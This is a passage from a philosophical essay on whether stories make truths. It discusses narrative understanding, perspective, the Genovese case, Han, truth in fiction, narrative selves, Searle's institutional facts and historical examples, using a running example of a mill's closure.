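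Stories may still be the best way to organise some kinds of facts. The owners of the mill agreed to a pay rise in 1990 and, if the memo is genuine, were planning the closure by 1991. To understand this, a reader needs to know what the owners wanted, what they expected and what changed their minds, in the right order, and that is difficult to put in a table.

### What stories add

*Narrative Understanding* (Prescott-Couch, 2024) defends narrative but starts by conceding a lot to its critics. It quotes the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who says that "we are suckers for a good story" and that the real explanations in science never take that form. Prescott-Couch agrees that stories are often a poor way to communicate causes, because their authors seldom state a hypothesis or compare it with alternatives. He also denies that stories have a special subject, such as the "meaning" of events. If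 the meaning of an eviction is that it destroys a family's sense of home, a writer can state this directly and argue for it.

Stories are not even especially good at conveying what an experience is like. Prescott-Couch discusses Kathryn Edin and Timothy Nelson's study of poor fathers in American cities, which describes how happy the men were to learn that their girlfriends were pregnant. Readers can't share that happiness because they already know that many of the men will leave their families.

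Prescott-Couch argues that stories do offer a different relation to the same information. He borrows the example of an ordinary phone book, which lists numbers by name, and a reverse one, which lists names by number. They contain the same facts, but only the reverse one is much use for finding out who called. Similarly, somebody who has read on Wikipedia that social inequality helped cause the French Revolution may know the explanation without being able to use it. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, he thinks that understanding also requires skills, such as working out what would have happened if things had been different. Matthew Desmond's *Evicted*, a book about landlords and tenants in Milwaukee, may help readers develop such skills. Tenants who fear eviction don't dare to ask for repairs, and after an eviction their children often have to change schools. Readers who have imagined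 this happening to particular families may find it easier to predict the effects of a change in housing policy.

Prescott-Couch admits that graphs and charts can also improve people's skills, so this doesn't make narrative special. He therefore adds attunement, which means having fitting feelings and motives reliably, not by luck. In his view, someone who correctly judges that a friend is in pain but feels no concern doesn't fully understand the situation. Stories are good at producing such responses because writers can control pace, detail and perspective.

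A reader might doubt that feelings are part of understanding, since a historian could explain the mill's closure perfectly without being sorry about it. Prescott-Couch replies that even if "understanding" is the wrong word, attunement is part of being a good person, so stories would still be valuable. It matters more for the dispute about truth that feelings have to fit what they are about. If Desmond had invented the evictions and presented them as real, his readers would have sympathized with people who did not exist. Prescott-Couch himself wants social scientists to discipline their stories with accurate facts and representative cases.

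### Taking over somebody's perspective

Stories that direct people's attention and feelings well also give the storyteller power. Rachel Fraser, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that someone who accepts another person's story relies on that person for both its statements and a way of organising them, including what to notice, what to ask next and what to infer.

A description of the mill could follow a weaver through the gate and past the old looms, or it could list the buildings and machines as a surveyor would. Both could contain the same facts, but the first would make it easier to imagine working there, and the second would make it easier to estimate what the site was worth. Fraser thinks listeners can hardly avoid being influenced this way, because they have to organise the facts as the story suggests to follow it at all. A story can therefore affect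 how people see things even if they don't trust the teller.

This is an important addition to the reliability claim, which was about what reports people believe. Philosophers often hold that we may believe what others tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. Fraser points out that this principle covers statements, and that we would need a separate argument to show that we may adopt a stranger's perspective as readily.

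According to the notice for her April talk, Columbia University's *Colloquium* (2026), Fraser has turned to what she calls narrative conflict, in which speakers place the same information in competing narrative frames. She asks whether speakers are responsible for their frames as witnesses are for their statements. It seems reasonable to hold speakers responsible for false beliefs they could have foreseen. If somebody tells Story B knowing that listeners will conclude that wages had no effect on the price of cloth, saying that every sentence was true is a weak excuse. Responsibility is harder to judge when the frame only makes listeners care more about the workers than the owners, without producing a false belief. Tozzi Thompson thinks historians have a responsibility to people whose voices earlier histories left out, which suggests that a choice of emphasis can also wrong someone.

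### When a story is a good guide

People also reason with stories that are not about them. Flowerree (2024), in *Reasoning Through Narrative*, imagines a professor who tells a discouraged graduate student how St George killed the dragon, and adds that the student is George and the dissertation is the dragon. The student concludes that he must be brave and not give up, but not that he needs armour. Another student, with a poster of the same scene on her wall, sees herself as the princess and concludes that she should wait for a strong man to rescue her.

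According to Flowerree, stories represent what is possible, likely, permitted or required. A story has no truth value until somebody applies it to a situation, when it yields claims that can be true or false, such as "You can finish your dissertation." She calls a way of reading a story a frame. A frame is reliable if the conclusions people draw with it are mostly accurate in the situations where they use it, and a false narrative is one that misleads them in those situations. Her account differs from van den Akker's view that the central thesis of a history is neither true nor false. It also differs from Han's view, because a frame can be very popular and still be unreliable.

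Flowerree's hardest example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing, and the case became the standard illustration of the "bystander effect", the idea that people in a group fail to help. In fact, neighbours tried to scare the attacker away, and one comforted Genovese until the ambulance came. Flowerree thinks the story's value as a guide depends more on whether the bystander effect is real than on what happened that night, although the error casts some doubt on the effect.

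Research on the effect shows how useful her distinction is. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let participants overhear what seemed to be a stranger having a seizure. When participants thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. But if five people each have a 31% chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues reported that at least one bystander had intervened in about nine in ten of the 219 public conflicts they studied on security-camera footage from three countries. So the experiment supports the lesson from the Genovese story that a person in a crowd is less likely to help, but the lesson that nobody will help is probably false.

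Nobody could have separated these two lessons by studying the story. Flowerree similarly writes that narratives are tools, and that people still need science and moral argument to find out whether a narrative is a good guide. She adds that shared stories are only as good as the communities they come from and tend to favour people who already have power.

### An orienting falsehood

Han thinks ordinary facts matter. In *Infocracia* he is alarmed that people are losing their belief in facts, and he thinks free speech becomes a farce when it has no connection with them. He distinguishes liars, who at least recognise the truth they are hiding, from Donald Trump, whom he calls "indifferent towards factual truth" (English wording quoted in Sánchez Lorda, 2026, *Between Critique and Determinism*). But he reserves the full sense of "truth" for narratives that give people meaning and orientation and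 hold a society together. If these effects were enough to make a narrative true, any false story that had them would be true.

Han's own example of the plague is a problem for him. The story of sin did give people orientation, since it told them to repent. In 1348 another story spread through Europe, that Jews had caused the plague by poisoning the wells. It also explained the deaths, told people what to do and united them against an enemy, and crowds in many towns murdered their Jewish neighbours. Pope Clement VI objected that the plague was killing Jews too, as well as people in places where no Jews lived. Both facts are information in Han's sense, and they were enough to show that the story was wrong.

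Han could answer that truth has to unite a whole society, and that this story divided one. But a false story can also unite everyone who hears it. If nobody had blamed the Jews and all of Europe had agreed that God was punishing it for its sins, divine punishment still would not have caused the plague.

Han seems to accept this when he discusses conspiracy theories. He thinks they give people identity and meaning, and that they resist fact-checking because they are coherent narratives. Yet he also calls them fictional, and describes their total explanation as a total lie. So a narrative can orient people without being true, and Han needs some other way to tell true narratives from false ones. He makes a similar observation about Hitler, who constantly claimed to speak for truth, and about the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith invents a Comrade Ogilvy to fit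 the party's story. It is an ordinary fact that Ogilvy never existed, and the coherence of the party's story doesn't make up for that. Han also compares people online with the prisoners in Plato's cave, who he says were intoxicated by mythical images. Those prisoners already had stories, but they had to leave the cave to find the truth.

It is also doubtful that people today lack stories. In *Die Krise der Narration*, Han describes a "narrative vacuum" beneath all the current talk about narratives, but Sánchez Lorda complains that Han's *Infocracy* offers no empirical evidence for its claims. Han says that Trump's falsehoods never form a narrative. *American Affairs* disagrees, arguing that Trump's first campaign told a story about American economic decline that made sense of many voters' daily experience.

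Han's remarks are more convincing as an account of what people want from truth. In 1894 Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium that causes plague, and doctors now treat the disease with antibiotics. This knowledge is much better guidance for avoiding death from plague than the story of sin was, but unlike that story, it was never meant to tell a dying person how to face death.

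## Facts that stories do make: fiction, selves and institutions

Some truths depend on what people write, tell or accept. Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that he does, and banknotes are money partly because people accept them as money. The constitution claim is most plausible in cases like these. But however many people believed that God had sent the plague to punish them, their belief did not make it true.

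### Holmes's address

No real detective called Sherlock Holmes ever lived in Baker Street, yet "Baker Street" is the right answer to a quiz question about where Holmes lived. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) explained this by supposing that we usually leave out some words. On his account, "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is short for "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street", which is true. Other statements about Holmes don't need the extra words. "Conan Doyle created Holmes", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems true as it stands, but it is false in the stories, where nobody invented him.

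Adding "According to Story B" to "The mill closed" turns a statement about a mill into one about a story. Nothing is lost by doing this with statements about Sherlock Holmes, because he never existed.

Lewis also wanted to know what decides whether something is true in a story. It can't just be the words on the page, since Holmes has two nostrils in the stories whether or not Doyle mentions them. Lewis's answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, follows his argument through these steps:

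1. A first attempt is to call something true in the stories if it is true in every world where the plot takes place. But by a wild coincidence, a real man unknown to Doyle might have done everything that Holmes does. Our world would then be one of those worlds, though the stories would still be fiction.
2. Lewis therefore counted only worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact. Doyle was making it up, so our world is not one of them, whatever the coincidence.
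3. These worlds still differ in everything that Doyle left out. Lewis kept the ones most like ours, where men normally have two nostrils. In another version of the theory, he kept the ones most like the world as Doyle's first readers believed it to be.

The two versions can give different results. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake killed a woman after climbing down a bell rope. A zoologist later argued that the kind of snake Doyle seems to have had in mind can't climb ropes. Holmes may have got the case wrong if we fill the gaps in the story with facts about our world, but he got it right if we fill them with what Doyle's readers believed.

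Even in fiction, the storyteller doesn't make up all the facts. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, it takes longer to walk from Holmes's rooms to Waterloo than to Paddington because of where the two stations are in London.

Truth in fiction also has features that would be very odd in history. The Sherlock Holmes stories leave open whether Inspector Lestrade has type O blood, and there is nothing more to find out. Watson has a single war wound, which is in his shoulder in one story and his leg in another. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis concluded that it is true in the stories that the wound was in Watson's shoulder, and true that it was in his leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places. Doyle killed Holmes at the Reichenbach Falls in 1893, and ten years later wrote that he had survived. A real army doctor with one wound has it in one place, however confused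 his memoirs are, and no biographer can make it true that someone who died at a waterfall survived. Historians could do such things if narratives made truths about the past as Doyle made truths about Holmes.

García-Carpintero argues that Lewis's theory fails for some fictions. In a very short story by Julio Cortázar, a man sits reading a novel about a murder, and the victim turns out to be the man himself. Readers work this out from the title and from the resemblance between the man's surroundings and the novel's. The theory fails here because it is hard to imagine anyone reporting these events as known fact. García-Carpintero thinks we should start from what the author invites readers to imagine, an idea he develops from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Lewis came to accept much of Walton's account, in which storytellers and their audiences play a game of make-believe. On either theory,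 a truth in fiction is a truth about what an author did and how readers respond to it, and someone who has never read Doyle can be wrong about what is true in his stories.

Lewis thought fiction could also lead people to truths about the real world. Readers may notice that something is obviously true in a novel, ask whether it is true outside the novel, and realise that they already had plenty of evidence for it. But he added that their evidence may be misleading, in which case the novel will spread an error.

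### Life stories

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that selves have something in common with Holmes. In a 1988 article he called people "virtuoso novelists" who try to make all their behaviour fit a single good story, with the self as its chief fictional character. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compared a self to a centre of gravity, which has no mass or colour and is not an extra thing in the universe beyond its atoms. He called a centre of gravity "a theorist's fiction", but one with a well-defined role in physics.

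A centre of gravity's role in explaining how things balance limits what anyone can truthfully say about it. If a light bar a metre long has a three-kilogram weight at one end and a one-kilogram weight at the other, its centre of gravity is 25 centimetres from the heavier end, and the bar will not balance at its middle. If selves are like this, what people do and what happens to them determine which descriptions of them are right. In *Artifactual selves*, a reply to a critic, Dennett (2016) denied that the self is an illusion and called it an abstraction, like the Equator, dollars or software.

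Marya Schechtman's *The Constitution of Selves* (2018, first published in 1996) gives self-narratives a larger role. Schechtman observes that someone with amnesia who asks "Who am I?" wants to know which human being they are, while a confused adolescent who asks it wants to know what kind of person they are. Her theory is about the adolescent's question. A review of the book in *Metapsychology* quotes her view that one constitutes oneself by "organizing one's experience according to an implicit narrative".

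Suppose a weaver comes to see the pay claim of 1990 as the moment she learned to stand up for herself. Because she sees it this way, she speaks up in later jobs and joins the town council. Her story has helped make it true that the pay claim is central to who she is. But it can't make it true that she spoke at the union meeting if she stayed at home.

Schechtman agrees, since she requires a self-narrative to be essentially accurate. If the narrative made everything about the person true, it could not be inaccurate, and the requirement would make no sense. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and so denies full personhood to many people with psychiatric disabilities. Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera (2010) also find her accuracy requirement too restrictive, after considering the case of Elyn Saks, an American law professor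 with schizophrenia.

This is a serious objection to a theory of who counts as a person, but it doesn't require anyone to accept delusions as true. Someone who has recovered from a psychotic episode can include it in an accurate life story by saying that she once had false beliefs.

Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), denies that everybody has a life story. He rejects both the psychological thesis, that people normally experience their lives as narratives, and the ethical thesis, that they need to do so in order to live well. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, naturally think of their present self as having been there in the distant past. Episodic people do not, even though they know they are the same human beings as before. Strawson calls himself Episodic and says he has "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative". He can remember falling out of a boat without feeling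 that it happened to the self who now remembers it. He also cites the French essayist Montaigne, who had a terrible memory but a gift for friendship.

On Schechtman's strongest formulation, Strawson would not fully be a person, which is hard to believe given that he writes essays and keeps his friends. His evidence is mostly his own experience and his impressions of writers, so it doesn't show how common Episodic people are, but a single exception is enough to refute a claim about everyone. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that Saks's illness shows what a truly episodic life is like, and that it destroys a person's sense of identity. Strawson could say that his case is different because he has a stable character and an ordinary memory. Lukić (2024) concedes a few exceptions but holds that they only limit the narrative view and don't provide an alternative to it.

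Elisabeth Camp raises a different problem in *Stories and Selves* (2024). The meaning of an event in a story depends on how the story ends. So if a self is the protagonist of a lifelong story, who somebody is now depends on an ending that nobody yet knows. Danto's narrative sentences don't raise this problem, since people don't need to know today how later historians will describe them.

Strawson also thinks that telling one's life story tends to make it less accurate, because people alter their memories a little every time they recall them. He cites John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified in 1973 about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes of those conversations later showed that Dean had been right about each person's basic position but often wrong about what people had said. Although the story was partly about himself, Dean's account could not overrule the tapes.

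### Banknotes

Money is a harder case for a realist, because the facts about it are not confined to a book or one person's life. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) proposes a rough test for such facts, asking whether they could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. The earth would still have attracted the moon, but no piece of paper would have been a twenty-dollar bill. Searle calls facts of the second kind observer-relative. They are still objective in the sense that individuals can be wrong about them. He would be mistaken, for example, if he believed the bill in his hand was not money.

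John Searle's formula for institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". Certain pieces of paper (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). In another of his examples, a village builds a wall around its houses that is high enough to keep people out. The wall decays until only a line of stones is left, but the line still keeps people out because the villagers accept it as a boundary that they must not cross. The formula can apply repeatedly. Making certain noises counts as speaking a sentence of English, speaking that sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise may count as entering into a contract.

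In 1990, a ten-pound note with a portrait of Florence Nightingale was money because of what people accepted, including the authority of the Bank of England. In 1994 the Bank withdrew the design, and shops no longer had to take it. Both facts depended on people's acceptance and the rules they accepted. But acceptance could not change when the note was printed. If it was printed in 1988 and everyone in a town believed it was printed in 1990, everyone in the town was wrong. Nor could their belief turn a good forgery into a note that the Bank had issued, though the forger might spend it easily.

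The philosopher Barry Smith objected to Searle that a lot of money has no physical object to serve as X. Searle had suggested that a blip on a computer disk could count as money, but Smith pointed out that nobody can buy anything with a blip, which is only a record of money. Searle accepted the point. In *Social Ontology* he says that a society could have money without any currency, as long as it recorded amounts that people could use to buy things. He compares this with chess, which good players can play blindfold. What matters in both cases is what people are entitled to do.

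A correspondence theorist can treat money like the office of Governor of New York. People's attitudes make the note money, and "This note is money" is then true because the note is money. Searle saw no conflict between correspondence and facts that depend on attitudes, and he ended *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), whose argument *Social Ontology* takes further, with a chapter on truth and correspondence.

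Some statements do seem to make themselves true. When a government with the proper authority declares that its country is at war, the declaration puts the country at war. But a newspaper that reports the war the next morning is right only because the government made that declaration. In the same way, a historian's account is true only if the events it describes happened.

Using money to support the constitution claim raises a further difficulty. Searle thinks institutions depend on language, because nobody could treat a piece of paper as money without some way of representing it as money. He doesn't say they depend on narrative. The rule "These notes count as ten pounds" has no plot or events.

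### Nations and their stories

Nations look more promising, since their members usually have a story about how the nation came to exist. According to *Narratives and the Member's Perspective* (2025), both philosophers and social scientists have proposed that a common narrative constitutes a group's meaningfulness. On this view, a group holds together through coherence, as its story does. The paper itself works towards an "inter-narrative" approach that starts from the members' perspective.

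Groups often survive without a single common story. Some people in the town around the mill believe Story A and others believe Story B, but it is still one town. They may even recognise each other as its people partly because they have been arguing about the same closure for thirty years. Other groups hardly need a story. A company exists once somebody has properly registered it, even if none of its shareholders could say why it was founded.

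A shared story that helps to create a nation need not be true. In an 1882 lecture, the French historian Ernest Renan argued that forgetting, and even getting history wrong, was essential to making a nation, and that historical research could therefore endanger one. Most historians now think that William Tell never existed, for example, but generations of Swiss people came to see themselves as one people partly by telling each other how he shot an apple off his son's head. If so, the story helped to make it true that there is a Swiss nation, without making its own account of Tell true.

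A story can cause or even constitute a fact without becoming true itself, and the fact may be one the story never mentions. The constitution claim does not separate making a fact from being true.

### When a revolution has begun

Some historical facts do belong in Searle's class. "A revolution had begun in France by the end of July 1789" is probably one, at least in part. The American historian William Sewell argued in 1996 that when a crowd took the Bastille on 14 July, it was not yet clear what had happened. Over the following days, deputies in the National Assembly came to see the violence as an expression of the people's will rather than as a riot, and this helped to create the modern idea of a revolution. If Sewell is right, the interpretation was part of the event, because people who thought they were living through a revolution acted differently from people who thought they were facing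 a riot.

But the people whose interpretation mattered were there at the time. A historian writing two centuries later can't change how many deputies saw it that way in July 1789, and could be wrong about the number. By contrast, few of the people who built the first cotton mills thought they were part of an industrial revolution. The name became common only in the 1880s, long after those mills opened. Later writers used it to group together changes, such as the rise in cloth output, that had happened without it.

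The hardest cases for a realist are those in which a later decision gives a past event a new status. Henry VIII married Catherine of Aragon in June 1509. In May 1533 Thomas Cranmer, the Archbishop of Canterbury, ruled that the marriage had never been valid, and the following year Pope Clement VII ruled that it was valid. So under English law Catherine had never been Henry's wife, while under Rome's law she had been his wife since 1509. Both statements can be true, because Searle's formula includes the context, and the two courts were applying the rules of different institutions.

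Cranmer's ruling changed what the wedding counted as in England, with serious consequences for Catherine and her daughter Mary. It couldn't change whether there had been a ceremony, or whether Catherine had slept with her first husband, Henry's brother Arthur. Much of the argument had been about Arthur, and Catherine swore that she had never slept with him.

The chronicle of the mill also consists largely of institutional facts. Besides the import quotas, it includes a pay rise, which the workers got because the two sides signed an agreement, and a dividend, which existed only because the directors declared it. A realist about the past would therefore be wrong to describe these events as independent of everyone's attitudes. But they depended on the attitudes of the workers, directors and officials of the early 1990s. Someone who tells Story B today can rely on the dividend or misreport it,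 but cannot declare or cancel it.
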